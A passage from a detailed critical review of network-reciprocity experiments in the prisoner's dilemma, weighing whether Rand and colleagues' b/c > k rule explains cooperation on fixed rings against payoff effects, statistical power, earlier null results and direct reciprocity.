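Cooperation did not differ significantly in the first round. By the last round, people with fixed neighbours cooperated more where the rule held than where it failed (P = 0.002). Where it held, they also cooperated more than people with shuffled neighbours (P = 0.033).

Rand and colleagues describe cooperation as stable when b/c > k, but this refers to the second half of the game. Over the full 15 rounds, cooperation fell even in the treatments that met this condition. From round 9 onwards, it showed no significant trend in those treatments (P = 0.838) but kept falling in the others (P = 0.028).

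Seven rounds are too few to tell a plateau from a slow decline. The margin of error around the flat trend includes the decline seen in the other treatments. If the second half begins at round 8 instead, the estimated decline in the favourable treatments is more than half as steep as in the unfavourable ones. There is much stronger evidence that cooperation fell more slowly in the favourable treatments over the whole game (P = 0.001). The evidence that it can level off at a high rate comes mainly from the 50-round laboratory experiment, which tested only one combination.

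### The rule or the payoffs

People might cooperate more when the benefits are larger relative to the cost, whatever the network. The benefit-to-cost ratio averages 5.3 in the three favourable combinations and 3.3 in the other six. *Physics of human cooperation* (2018), by Sánchez, who also worked on the Madrid and high-school experiments, makes this objection, arguing that when the rule is satisfied, cooperation typically costs little and is therefore easier to maintain.

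Rand and colleagues tested this by adding the ratio to their statistical models. The difference in last-round cooperation shrank and was only just significant (P = 0.047), while the slower decline remained more clearly significant (P = 0.004). In the last-round model, satisfying the rule multiplied the odds of cooperating by about 1.6, and raising the ratio from 2 to 6 multiplied them by about 1.7. Payoffs therefore had a substantial effect but did not explain the whole difference.

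The favourable combinations also have fewer neighbours, 2.7 on average compared with 4.7. People might respond gradually to both the ratio and the number of neighbours, with no distinct change where the two are equal. Comparing the combinations below, at and above the threshold is one way to check this.

| Combinations | Average b/c | Average number of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| b/c < k | 2.7 | 5.3 |
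| b/c = k | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| b/c > k | 5.3 | 2.7 |

Last-round cooperation did not differ significantly between the first two groups (P = 0.355) but was significantly higher in the third than in the second (P = 0.034). The averages change by equal amounts from one row to the next, so a simple gradual response would produce two similar increases in cooperation. The results fit a threshold, but each group had only 12 sessions, and a modest difference between the first two could have gone unnoticed.

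Sánchez also objects that cooperation did not rise steadily as conditions became more favourable. Among the three combinations that satisfy the rule, last-round cooperation was highest where the margin was smallest (a ratio of 6 with four neighbours) and lowest where it was largest (a ratio of 6 with two neighbours). Chance could have produced this order, since each combination had only four sessions, and the rule does not predict how many people will cooperate. Still, there is no evidence that a wider margin helped once the rule was satisfied.

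### Clusters and earnings

Cooperators clustered together when the rule held. Assortment rose quickly in the first few rounds and averaged 0.14 over the game, meaning that a cooperator's neighbours were 14 percentage points more likely to cooperate than a defector's. Assortment was about zero when the rule failed, and shuffling removed it even when the rule held.

Without random switching, the imitation model produces far more assortment, at 1 with two neighbours and 1/3 with four. The observed assortment was also too low for cooperators to earn more than defectors. A cooperator pays c per neighbour and gains b for each extra neighbour who cooperates, so cooperators earn more only if assortment is greater than c/b, which is 1/4 when b/c is 4 and 1/6 when b/c is 6.

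The earnings agree with this calculation.

| Treatment | Average cost of cooperating | How much less cooperators earned than defectors |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed neighbours, b/c > k | 27 | 7 |
| Fixed neighbours, b/c ≤ k | 47 | 43 |
| Shuffled neighbours, b/c > k | 27 | 25 |

(Points per round. The costs are averages over the combinations in each group.)

With fixed neighbours and a favourable ratio, cooperators recovered about three-quarters of their costs by having more cooperative neighbours. Rand and colleagues report that defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators in these treatments (P = 0.152, after adjusting earnings for the size of the payoffs). This is a weaker result than cooperators earning more, because someone who copied whichever behaviour earned more on average across the session would still have had a slight reason to defect.

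### How often cooperators switched

Clusters of cooperators last only if the people inside them keep cooperating. Cooperators whose neighbours had all cooperated defected in the next round 5.1 per cent of the time where the rule held and 14.1 per cent of the time where it did not (P = 0.010). If all the neighbours kept cooperating, a player would have a 59 per cent chance of cooperating for ten more rounds at the lower rate and a 22 per cent chance at the higher one. Traulsen and colleagues had found a defection rate of 28 per cent, at which a player would have almost no chance of cooperating for that long.

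Switching from defection to cooperation did not depend significantly on whether the rule held. Defectors surrounded by defectors tried cooperating 17.4 per cent of the time where it held and 15.7 per cent where it failed. The two cases differed in how often people stopped cooperating when everyone around them was cooperating.

One possible reason is that players surrounded by cooperators had less to gain by defecting in the favourable combinations, where cooperators gave up an average of 27 points a round, compared with 47 in the others. Rand and colleagues suggest that people may judge whether a game is favourable to cooperation and experiment less if it is. Under either explanation, random switching depends partly on the payoffs, whereas the imitation models treat its rate as fixed.

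All three favourable combinations still meet the required ratio when Rand and colleagues raise it to allow for a 5.1 per cent switching rate. But they measured that rate in the same treatments whose success they wanted to explain. At a rate of 14.1 per cent, their formula for two neighbours requires a ratio of about 4.7, and the combination with a ratio of 4 would fall short. The adjusted rule therefore cannot forecast the outcome from the payoffs and the network alone.

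Another problem with the adjusted threshold for four neighbours is that it comes from a formula for a network without loops. On a ring where each player has four neighbours, half of all pairs of a player's neighbours are linked, though Rand and colleagues expect the formula to be a good approximation. Much of the similarity between neighbours on such a ring comes from copying that happened many steps earlier, so random switching has more time to erase it. Solving the same weak-selection model for a ring of 24 players gives a threshold of about 12 instead of 5.

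Group size also matters. With no random switching, 24 players with four neighbours need a ratio of 5.5, and groups of 20 or fewer need at least 6. The smallest session in the online experiment had 15 players. The combination of a ratio of 6 and four neighbours therefore satisfies the simple rule but not the corrected one, yet it had the highest last-round cooperation of the three. The simple rule predicted people's behaviour better than the more exact version of the model behind it. This is a reason to doubt that people cooperated because they imitated in the way the model assumes.

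### Whether the rule is necessary

Perc and colleagues, whose review Rand co-wrote, summarise the result as showing that fixed networks can stabilise cooperation, but only when b/c > k. The online experiment directly tested one part of this claim and found that cooperation on fixed rings was higher when the rule held. It did not test the other part, that fixed neighbours are better than shuffled ones only when the rule holds, because the six combinations that did not satisfy the rule had no shuffled controls. In those combinations, fixed neighbours might have slowed the decline in cooperation without stopping it.

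A simulation lends some support to the second claim. In *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* (Ezaki and Masuda, 2017), simulated players on fixed and shuffled rings learned from their own earnings. Fixing the neighbours increased cooperation only when the benefit-to-cost ratio was large and each player had few neighbours.

A later experiment suggests the opposite. Li, Jusup and colleagues, in *Punishment diminishes the benefits of network reciprocity in social dilemma experiments*, recruited 225 people in China for three treatments of 50 rounds each. In two of the treatments, players could only cooperate or defect, and each had two neighbours, who stayed the same in one treatment and changed every round in the other. A player who cooperated instead of defecting gave up 2 points per neighbour, and each neighbour gained 4. The ratio was 2, equal to the number of neighbours,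 so the rule was not satisfied.

People nevertheless cooperated much more when their neighbours were fixed. The median player cooperated in 38 per cent of rounds with fixed neighbours, compared with 4 per cent with shuffled ones. After the first ten rounds, cooperation rose slightly with fixed neighbours and stayed very low with shuffled ones. People who cooperated more often earned more over the game when their neighbours were fixed, but less when their neighbours were shuffled.

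Li and colleagues tested the difference by comparing individual players, who are not independent, so their P value of less than one in a billion overstates the certainty. But the difference is about twice as large as in the Yale laboratory, and it is good evidence that people can benefit from fixed neighbours even when b/c is not greater than k. The game may have felt different from Rand's, because defecting took a point from each neighbour instead of withholding a benefit.

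### What a ring can show about structure

Neither of Rand and colleagues' experiments compared a ring with a clique, a lattice or a small-world network of the same degree. Such a comparison would barely have been possible for two of the three favourable combinations, because each player had only two neighbours. A connected network in which everyone has two neighbours must be a ring. The only alternative is to divide the players into several smaller rings, the smallest being cliques of three. Only the combination with four neighbours allowed a different connected shape.

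Changing the number of neighbours on a ring also changes other features of the game.

| Neighbours | Clustering coefficient | Average path length, 24 players | Cost of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 6.3 | 20 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3.4 | 40 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 60 |

If people cooperate less with six neighbours than with two, the cause could be the number of neighbours, the higher clustering, the shorter paths or the higher cost of each decision to cooperate. Under the benefit-to-cost rule, the cause is the number of neighbours, but the four can't be separated with these data. Comparing networks in which each person has the same number of neighbours would at least hold that number and the cost of each decision constant.

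*Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (Han, Battu and colleagues, 2024) also calls rings "very peculiar" networks, because path length grows in proportion to the number of players. In more realistic social networks it grows far more slowly. This matters less when the group is small and each player has many neighbours. In a ring of 24 players with six neighbours each, the average path is 2.4 links, not much longer than the 2.0 in Suri and Watts's random network, where players had five neighbours. The difference from most social networks is much greater when players have two neighbours, which is the case with the most evidence of stable cooperation. Rand and colleagues themselves say that other network structures still need testing.

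The experiments therefore support only the claim that, on a ring with a favourable benefit-to-cost ratio, people cooperate more when they keep the same neighbours than when their neighbours keep changing. This claim is narrower than many imitation models' predictions about network shape, and it is compatible with Suri and Watts's finding of no significant difference in cooperation between networks of equal degree.

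### The laboratory and the online players

Sánchez puts cooperation at about 80 per cent in the laboratory experiment and 40 per cent in the online one, and regards the discrepancy as a reason to doubt the result. Both experiments included a ratio of 6 with two neighbours, so the rule cannot explain the difference. The online groups were three times as large, and their players were more varied. A point was worth a third of a cent in the laboratory and a tenth of a cent online.

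Fixed neighbours led to more cooperation than shuffled ones in both experiments, and the difference in overall cooperation between the experiments does not invalidate those comparisons. But that difference, about 40 percentage points, is more than twice the effect of fixing the neighbours in either experiment. How many people cooperate clearly depends on much more than the payoff ratio and the number of neighbours.

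Sánchez is also concerned about Mechanical Turk. A pool of some 30,000 workers takes part in more than 1,000 experiments a year, and their behaviour varies with factors such as the time of day. Rand and colleagues acknowledge that experimenters have less control online, where one person might pose as several players or several people might share one player's role. But they point to earlier studies, including Suri and Watts's preliminary games, in which online players behaved much like laboratory participants.

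Players could also leave the online game, and an average of 1.4 per session had dropped out by the last round. When someone left, the software closed the gap in the ring and linked the remaining players to new neighbours without telling them, so a few supposedly fixed neighbours changed. Dropouts were about equally common in all treatments, so they are unlikely to explain the differences between them. The laboratory experiment avoided the problems of online recruitment, but only the online one compared different ratios and numbers of neighbours. Sánchez reasonably calls for replications.

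Another limit that Rand and colleagues discuss is that the rule ignores the length of the game, because the simulated players do not look ahead. Real people do look ahead, and in two-person repeated games they cooperate more when they expect more rounds. The online players did not know when their game would end, and Rand and colleagues assumed that the students would lose count over 50 rounds. A favourable ratio might do less to sustain cooperation in a short game with a known end, such as Suri and Watts's ten rounds.

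## Can the benefit-to-cost rule explain the earlier null results?

Rand and colleagues argue that earlier experiments found no significant benefit from a fixed network because their benefit-to-cost ratios (b/c) were too low for the number of neighbours (k). If so, these null results are consistent with the imitation models, which predict that cooperation fails when b/c is no greater than k. *Direct reciprocity and model-predictive rationality explain network reciprocity over social ties* repeats the argument and adds that newer experiments with high enough ratios found more cooperation. Whether an earlier experiment's ratio was too low is easy to check from the payoffs, the number of neighbours and the number of players.

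### Payoffs and thresholds

The table compares each experiment's b/c with two thresholds, k for a large network and (N − 2)/(N/k − 2), which is higher, for a network of N players. If a game has no single cost of cooperating, the table uses Q* instead of b/c. Ratios in bold exceed both thresholds.

| Experiment | Players per network | Neighbours (large-network threshold) | b/c or Q* | Finite-network threshold | Networks per treatment | Cooperation |
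|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchkamp and Nagel, circle | 18 | 4 | 5 | 6.4 | — | Not stable |
| Cassar, circle | 18 | 4 | 4 | 6.4 | 3 or 4 | Low by the end |
| Traulsen and colleagues, lattice | 16 | 4 | 3 | 7.0 | 15 fixed, 10 shuffled | Fell equally in both |
| Grujić and colleagues, Madrid lattice | 169 | 8 | 5.67 | 8.7 | 1 | Fell to about 20% |
| Suri and Watts, connected networks | 24 | 5 | 3.33 | 7.9 | 4 to 8 | Fell equally on all |
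| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 625 | 4 | **5.67** | 4.04 | 1 | Fell to about 30% |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, scale-free | 604 | 3.13 (average) | 5.67 | — | 1 | Fell to about 30% |
| Rand and colleagues, laboratory | 8 | 2 | **6** | 3.0 | 7 fixed, 6 shuffled | Stable if fixed |
| Rand and colleagues, online | 24 | 2 | **4** or **6** | 2.2 | 4 per combination | Higher if fixed |
| Rand and colleagues, online | 24 | 4 | **6** | 5.5 | 4 per combination | Higher if fixed |
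| *Do people imitate when making decisions?* | 16 | 4 | 5 | 7.0 | 5 and 4, all fixed | Fell to about 30% |

(The 18 players for Kirchkamp and Nagel come from the early version of their experiment. Dashes mark missing figures. The finite-network formula does not cover networks where people have unequal numbers of neighbours.)

The high-school experiment by Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues used T = 10, R = 7 and P = S = 0, which gives a Q* of 17/3, or 5.67. This is well above 4, the number of neighbours on the lattice. Correcting for the network's size of 625 players raises the threshold only slightly, to 623/(156.25 − 2), or 4.04. The Madrid experiment used the same payoffs but gave everyone eight neighbours, so its Q* was below the threshold.

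In the experiment by Suri and Watts, contributing a point cost a player 0.6 points and gave each of their five neighbours 0.4. The cost per neighbour is 0.6/5 = 0.12, so the benefit-to-cost ratio is 0.4/0.12 = 3.33. Rand and colleagues report 2.67, which would be correct for four neighbours. The mistake may come from a worked example in the players' instructions, which used four neighbours.

Both figures are below 5, so the correction doesn't affect the argument. In fact, the experiment would have fallen short with any number of neighbours. If each point contributed returns M points to the contributor and to each neighbour, then

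$$\frac{b}{c} = \frac{kM}{1-M}$$

This ratio is greater than k only if M is greater than 0.5. Adding neighbours raises the ratio and k in the same proportion, so a return of 0.4 is too low however many neighbours a player has.

Rand and colleagues are right about most of the earlier experiments. Six of the eight they discuss did not satisfy the rule. Four of these six are in the table: Cassar's, where the ratio only equalled the number of neighbours, and those by Traulsen and colleagues, Grujić and colleagues, and Suri and Watts. The other two of the six come from studies that also included networks players could change. One, by Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, had a ratio of 2 and an average of 3.25 neighbours. The other, by Wang, Suri and Watts, had a Q* of 2.2 and five neighbours.

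But these six results do not show that the rule is correct, because all six experiments would have come out the same way if a fixed network never helped people cooperate. The two explanations make different predictions only when the ratio is high enough, and experiments with high ratios have given conflicting results.

A low ratio does not guarantee a null result either. In the Chinese experiment by Li and colleagues, fixed neighbours raised cooperation a great deal even though the ratio only equalled the number of neighbours. The rule therefore can't fully explain why Cassar's players, whose ratio also equalled their number of neighbours, cooperated so little. *Do people imitate when making decisions?* nevertheless cites the Chinese experiment as confirming the rule.

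### Three experiments that satisfied the simple rule

Two of the earlier experiments satisfied b/c > k and still did not find stable cooperation. One was the high-school experiment. The other was by Kirchkamp and Nagel, who used a ratio of 5 and gave some players four neighbours. (Others had ten, which is too many for that ratio.)

Rand and colleagues offer a different explanation for each. Kirchkamp and Nagel did not tell players how the payoffs worked, so players had to infer this from what they and their neighbours earned. Rand and colleagues suggest that players therefore often tried both options, which breaks up clusters of cooperators. For the high-school experiment, they point to the use of only one network of each kind and to the players' age, which may have led to more experimenting and less strategic play.

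They proposed these explanations after the results were known, so the two experiments cannot count as support for the rule. The explanations may still be correct, but they need evidence of their own, such as an experiment that removes the supposed problem and finds stable cooperation.

The experiment in *Do people imitate when making decisions?* comes closest to such a test. The researchers chose payoffs of T = 6, R = 5, P = 1 and S = 0 to satisfy the rule, and they expected 45 to 60 per cent of players to cooperate. The 144 participants, mostly students at two universities in Brussels, saw the payoff table throughout and took a short test to check that they understood it. Cooperation still fell from 50 per cent to around 30 per cent within about ten rounds, and defectors earned significantly more than cooperators. The researchers suggest that the rule may need revising.

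Hidden payoffs, school-age players and a single network cannot explain this result. But the experiment had no control in which players' neighbours kept changing, so it doesn't show that fixed neighbours failed to help. Cooperation might have fallen further in such a control.

### Whether a better version of the rule fits

Network size better explains the results of two of the three experiments. The Brussels groups had 16 players with four neighbours each, so they needed a ratio of 7, not 4. If Kirchkamp and Nagel's later circles had 18 players like the early ones, they needed a ratio of 6.4. With four neighbours, a ratio of 5 is high enough only on networks of more than 32 players. This explanation follows directly from the imitation model, without assumptions about how people behaved in a particular experiment.

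However, it would be inconsistent to use the corrected rule to explain the null results and the simple rule to predict the positive ones, and the corrected rule fits the positive results badly. Among the favourable combinations that Rand and colleagues tested, the one that produced the most cooperation, a ratio of 6 with four neighbours, barely meets the corrected threshold even without random switching.

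Rand and colleagues also suggest why b/c > k might matter to people who do not imitate. When the rule holds, a cooperator needs only one cooperating neighbour to earn more than if everyone defected. People might keep cooperating as long as they earn at least as much as they would if everyone defected. This reasoning doesn't depend on the size of the network, so it could explain why the simple rule worked in small groups.

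But it makes the null results harder to explain. In Brussels, a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour earned 5 points, compared with 4 if everyone defected. In Kirchkamp and Nagel's experiment, the ratio was 5 and each player had four neighbours, so one cooperating neighbour also more than covered the cost of cooperating. In the Madrid and high-school experiments, cooperators earned nothing from a defecting neighbour, but two defectors also earned nothing from each other, so cooperating could never leave anyone worse off than universal defection, however many neighbours they had. If people reasoned this way, cooperation should have lasted in all four experiments.

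### The high-school lattice

The high-school lattice is the clearest problem for the rule, because cooperation fell from 60 to 30 per cent even though the lattice satisfies both the simple and the corrected version. Rand and colleagues are right that a single network is weak evidence, but a lattice of 625 people is more informative than one small group. It can be divided into 25 blocks of 25 people, each about the size of one of Rand and colleagues' online groups. If people mainly affect those close to them, distant blocks develop almost separately, and a few unusual blocks would barely change the overall average. The fall is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

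The single network is a more serious problem if something affected all the players at once, such as the wording of the instructions or the events of that day. The Madrid experiment also used only one network, but Rand and colleagues count its result as consistent with their rule. If a lack of repetition is a reason to set aside one experiment, it should also weaken the evidence from the other.

There is little evidence that age was the problem. The students were 17 or 18, not much younger than many university students in laboratory experiments. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues gave them a tutorial with questions to check that they understood the game, and written instructions they could consult at any time. Total earnings ranged from €2.49 to €40.48, so the students had some reason to take their choices seriously. The experiment did not compare age groups, but moody conditional cooperation also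 appeared in experiments with adults.

The students did switch often. According to the straight-line fit for the lattice, cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated still defected 42 per cent of the time, compared with 5.1 per cent in Rand and colleagues' favourable treatments. A rate of 5.1 per cent already raises the required benefit-to-cost ratio for four neighbours to 4.99, so a rate of 42 per cent would raise it well above the experiment's ratio of 5.67.

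The software caused a little of this switching. Students had 20 seconds to choose, and the computer made about 10 per cent of all choices because they ran out of time. It usually repeated the student's last choice but reversed it a tenth of the time, so about 1 per cent of all choices were random reversals. The students themselves must have made most of the other switches.

Frequent switching therefore reconciles the result with the imitation model, but it explains little. Cooperation will obviously not last if people stop cooperating 42 per cent of the time even when everyone around them cooperates. We still need to explain why they switched so often despite a favourable ratio. Rand and colleagues' idea that people experiment less in favourable games doesn't explain it, because this game was favourable by their own rule. Either people judge games in some other way or they switched for another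 reason.

### Whether players could see their neighbours' earnings

Hidden earnings are another possible reason for the null results, since people cannot copy high earners without knowing who they are. Rand and colleagues point out that four of the earlier experiments did not show players what their neighbours earned: Cassar's, Suri and Watts's, and the two that also studied changeable networks. Rand and colleagues would not expect stable cooperation in those experiments even at a favourable benefit-to-cost ratio.

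This weakens their main argument. All four experiments also had ratios that were too low, so their results can't show whether the payoffs or the missing information explains the null results. Only the experiments by Traulsen and colleagues and by Grujić and colleagues had ratios below the threshold and also showed players what their neighbours earned. The imitation model's explanation, that payoffs were too low, is therefore clearly supported by only two of the six experiments.

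The Brussels experiment also gives reason to doubt that showing earnings would have helped. It showed them in five groups and hid them in four, and the treatments were otherwise identical. The distribution of individual cooperation rates did not differ significantly between the two treatments (P = 0.60). In a statistical model of every choice, the odds of cooperating were about 28 per cent lower when players could see their neighbours' earnings. *Do people imitate when making decisions?* reports this difference as highly significant, but the model treats each of the 7,200 choices as independent. If choices by the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the margin of error is more than three times as large, and the result just misses the usual 5 per cent significance level. People within a group also influence one another, which makes the result even less certain.

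Kirchkamp and Nagel showed some players what each neighbour had earned, and showed others only the average earnings of the cooperators and of the defectors around them. The averages make it easy to see which choice is earning more, so they should help people who want to imitate success. *Do people imitate when making decisions?* reports no difference between the two treatments.

People may also have good reasons to ignore what they see. *Direct reciprocity and model-predictive rationality explain network reciprocity over social ties* points out that a neighbour who earns more may simply have more neighbours, or more cooperative ones. Copying that neighbour's choice would not reproduce those conditions.

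Information can still affect how individuals play. Boosey (2013) had people play a repeated public goods game on a circle and varied what they learned about others between rounds. Many people switched between free-riding, conditional cooperation and unconditional giving when the information changed. An experiment that hides earnings may therefore measure different behaviour from one that shows them, even if average cooperation is similar.

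The benefit-to-cost ratio could also matter even if players don't imitate each other. Ezaki and Masuda's reinforcement-learning simulations approximately reproduced both the null results and Rand and colleagues' positive result. Hiding neighbours' earnings would make no difference to players who learn only from their own.

### How large an effect the experiments could have missed

A null result is informative only if the experiment would probably have detected a real effect. That depends mainly on the number of separate networks, because choices within the same network, as in Cassar's games, are not independent. By adding people or rounds to one network, researchers can measure its behavior more precisely, but they learn little about how another network with the same structure would behave.

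A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference. The table gives the smallest difference that a conventional two-sided t-test at the 5 per cent level detects with 80 per cent power when each network counts as one observation. Differences are measured in standard deviations between networks in the same treatment, which show how much those networks differ by chance.

| Comparison | Networks | Detectable difference |
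|---|---|---|
| Suri and Watts, small-world or random | 4 and 4 | 2.4 |
| *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, earnings shown or hidden | 5 and 4 | 2.2 |
| Rand and colleagues, laboratory, fixed or shuffled | 7 and 6 | 1.7 |
| Traulsen and colleagues, fixed or shuffled | 15 and 10 | 1.2 |
| Rand and colleagues, online, fixed or shuffled | 12 and 12 | 1.2 |
| Rand and colleagues, online, rule met or not met | 12 and 24 | 1.0 |

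If each of 24 people independently had a 40 per cent chance of cooperating in a given round, the cooperation rate would vary between networks with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With four networks per treatment, a difference would have to be about 24 points to be detected 80 per cent of the time. A difference of 15 points, similar to those Rand and colleagues found, would be missed more than half the time. The real variation is probably larger because people influence one another, so a difference would have to be even larger to be detected as often.

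Suri and Watts could therefore have missed a moderate effect of network shape. Their test, like Cassar's, did not group choices by network, yet it found no significant difference, and the data show no sign of a large effect. But finding no significant difference between two shapes is evidence that cooperation on them is the same only if the margin of error is small enough to rule out differences that matter.

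The experiment by Traulsen and colleagues provides the most convincing null result because it had 25 separate groups, but its benefit-to-cost ratio of 3 was below the simple threshold of 4 and far below the corrected threshold of 7. The high-school lattice had a favourable ratio but only one network, and the Brussels experiment had nine networks but no shuffled control. None of the experiments in the table that found no effect of fixed neighbours had both a favourable ratio and enough networks to be confident of the result.

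### Applying the same standard to the positive result

Rand and colleagues' evidence also comes from a small number of networks. In the laboratory, fixed neighbours raised cooperation in the second half of the game by about 18 percentage points. If the session-level P value of 0.032 came from an ordinary t-test on a difference of that size, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 34 points. The experiment is reasonable evidence that fixed neighbours helped, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

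The online experiment had more sessions, and its analysis allowed for correlation between choices in the same session. The usual method tends to overstate certainty when there are only a few dozen sessions. If the published P values come from a normal distribution, as is standard for this kind of model, a simple adjustment is to recalculate them using a t distribution based on the number of sessions.

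| Online result | Sessions | Published P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| More last-round cooperation when the rule held | 36 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| The same, controlling for b/c | 36 | 0.047 | 0.055 |
| More last-round cooperation with fixed than shuffled neighbours | 24 | 0.033 | 0.044 |

The difference between favourable and unfavourable combinations holds up well. There is weaker evidence that the rule matters beyond the effect of a higher ratio, at least for cooperation in the last round. The comparison between fixed and shuffled neighbours is still significant, but only barely.

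That comparison also had limited power. Last-round cooperation was 11 points higher with fixed neighbours. With 12 sessions per treatment, the smallest difference an experiment can reliably detect is about 12 points if the standard deviation between sessions is 10 points, and it is larger if sessions vary more. Significant estimates from low-powered experiments tend to be too high, because smaller estimates would not have reached significance. The true benefit of fixed neighbours in these online games may therefore be less than 11 points.

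A stronger test is feasible. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation with 80 per cent power takes 17 networks per treatment. With 24 people per network and two treatments, that is 816 people, fewer than the 1,163 in the online experiment. Detecting half a standard deviation takes 64 networks per treatment. The researchers could have divided the 1,229 high-school students into 25 lattices of 48 people with four neighbours each, keeping neighbours fixed in about half the lattices and shuffling them in the rest. The corrected threshold would have been 4.6, still below the experiment's benefit-to-cost ratio of 5.67.

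## Do fixed neighbours cooperate because of clustering or because of reciprocity?

Shuffling destroys both the clusters of cooperators and the lasting relationships between players. Either loss could explain why people in Rand and colleagues' experiments cooperated more when they kept their neighbours. The structure of the network helps cooperation if the clusters matter, but if only the relationships matter, the network helps just by keeping the same people together, which an ordinary two-person repeated game also does.

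### Four explanations

| Explanation | What players react to | Why keeping neighbours helps | When cooperation should last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters and imitation | Neighbours' earnings | Grouped cooperators earn more, and others copy them | b/c > k on a large network, never in a clique |
| Direct reciprocity | Neighbours' past choices | Neighbours can return help or withdraw it | High benefits and few partners, in cliques as well as on rings |
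| Break-even rule | Own earnings, compared with universal defection | Two neighbouring cooperators keep covering each other's costs | b/c > k on any network, including a clique |
| Reinforcement learning | Own earnings, compared with what they hope for | Help encourages a cooperating neighbour to cooperate again | Depends on what players hope for |

Assortment, the tendency of cooperators to have more cooperative neighbours than defectors do, cannot show whether cooperation comes from clustering or from reciprocity. Li and colleagues found assortment on their fixed ring and call clustering the key mechanism behind the cooperation there. But neighbours who answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection also become alike, without anyone copying a high earner, so the clusters may be a result of reciprocity and not the cause of cooperation.

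Under the break-even rule, the simplest of the four to work through, cooperators continue if they earn more than they would if everyone defected, and otherwise defect for good. When b/c > k, one cooperating neighbour is enough to keep a player cooperating. On a large ring with two neighbours each, if 65 per cent of players cooperate at first, in random positions, 12 per cent of these cooperators have no cooperating neighbour and defect. The rest have at least one neighbour who also continues, so cooperation stays at 57 per cent. If the players change places every round, some cooperators land between two defectors each time, and cooperation falls below 20 per cent after four rounds of switching to defection. This rule therefore produces both the plateau and the decline under shuffling, although real players in shuffled groups stopped cooperating much more slowly.

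The calculation also gives 57 per cent if the players sit in separate cliques of three. As long as one cooperating neighbour is enough, only the number of neighbours matters. The arrangement of links could matter below the threshold, where a cooperator needs two or more cooperating neighbours. Three cooperators in a triangle can then support one another, while three in a row cannot.

If people cooperate whenever this leaves them no worse off than universal defection, as Rand and colleagues suggest, cooperation should also last when b/c equals k. In their online experiment, cooperation was not significantly higher when b/c equalled k than when b/c was below k, but it did last in the experiment by Li and colleagues, where b/c and k were both 2.

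### Repeated play with lower returns

Rand and colleagues address the objection that their result is only an effect of repeated play. They reply that players in earlier network experiments also kept the same neighbours, yet cooperation declined. In those experiments that included a shuffled control, players with fixed neighbours cooperated no more than those whose neighbours changed. They conclude that the stability they observed when b/c > k "is not driven purely by repeated game effects".

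Theories of repeated games predict that cooperation depends on how tempting defection is, not that repetition always sustains it, so the reply doesn't refute them. In a donation game, a lone defector among cooperators gains c per neighbour, while universal cooperation is worth b − c per neighbour to each player. The ratio c/(b − c) measures the temptation. It was 50 per cent in the experiment by Traulsen and colleagues and 33 per cent in Cassar's, compared with 20 per cent in Rand and colleagues' laboratory experiment. The earlier games were worse for both reciprocity and imitation, so their failure to sustain cooperation doesn't favour either explanation.

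Payoffs of this kind also matter in repeated play without a network. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in multiplayer dilemmas*, had people in Düsseldorf play prisoner's dilemmas in closed groups with three sets of payoffs. In the basic game, everyone earned 14 if all cooperated and 10 if all defected, while a lone defector earned 18 and a lone cooperator 6. Raising the lone defector's earnings to 22 lowered cooperation by about 12 percentage points on average. Lowering the lone cooperator's earnings to 2 reduced it by about 9.

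The treatments in Rand and colleagues' own experiment are better evidence for their reply. With a ratio of 6, the temptation is 20 per cent whether a player has two neighbours or six. Yet the treatment with six neighbours at this ratio belongs to the group in which cooperation kept falling. A reciprocity explanation therefore has to account for why more neighbours make cooperation harder when the relative payoffs are the same.

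### More partners without a network

Martínez-Martínez and Normann supply a reason, because they also varied group size. In each session, about 24 people played 21 games in groups of two, three, four, six or nine, joining a new group for each game. Games ended at random, after 60 seconds on average. Players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment and saw what share of their group was cooperating. The four key payoffs were the same in every group size, so a player in a large group had no more to gain from defecting than a player in a pair.

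Cooperation fell with group size, from 57 per cent in pairs to 13 per cent in groups of nine. All members often cooperated in groups of two or three, but hardly ever in groups of four or more. As players gained experience, cooperation rose by 29 percentage points in pairs and by 45 points in groups of three between the first seven games and the last seven, but it did not rise in larger groups.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute this to strategic uncertainty, the risk that somebody in the group will not cooperate. Suppose players either cooperate until someone defects and then defect for good, or defect from the start. A player believes that each of k partners will independently choose the cooperative strategy with probability p. Cooperating in the first round costs c per partner. It pays off later only if all k partners are cooperative, which has probability p^k. If δ is the probability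 of another round, cooperating is worthwhile when

$$p^k\,(b-c)\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \geq c$$

The required p rises with k because a single defector is enough to end cooperation. Rand and colleagues' payoffs also keep the relative gains and losses constant as k changes, so the formula applies to their nine combinations. The table shows the required p if players expect 15 rounds on average and treat their neighbourhood as a closed group. Bold marks the combinations where b/c > k.

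| Neighbours | b/c = 2 | b/c = 4 | b/c = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27% | **15%** | **12%** |
| 4 | 52% | 39% | **35%** |
| 6 | 64% | 54% | 49% |

The combinations that satisfy the benefit-to-cost rule are mostly also the ones where reciprocity is least risky. The two accounts give different predictions for one pair of combinations. A ratio of 2 with two neighbours looks safer for reciprocity than a ratio of 6 with four neighbours, but only the second satisfies the rule. Rand and colleagues' results support the rule. The second combination had the highest last-round cooperation of the three favourable ones, while the first had the lowest of the three where b/c equals k. This is weak evidence because each combination had only four sessions. The calculation is also only approximate on a ring, where neighbours have other neighbours to respond to.

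Cooperation in closed groups is harder to explain by imitation. In the weak-selection model, selection never favours cooperation in a clique, yet groups of three learned to cooperate. Their basic payoffs were equivalent to a donation game in which a cooperator gives up 4 points to provide 8, a benefit-to-cost ratio of only 2.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann also ran sessions in which players set their level of cooperation with a slider. Cooperation was much lower than when players had only two options, and it did not build up gradually. Suri and Watts's players also chose how much to contribute, while Rand and colleagues' players had two options. This is another difference, unrelated to the network, between the null results and the exception.

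### Learning without copying

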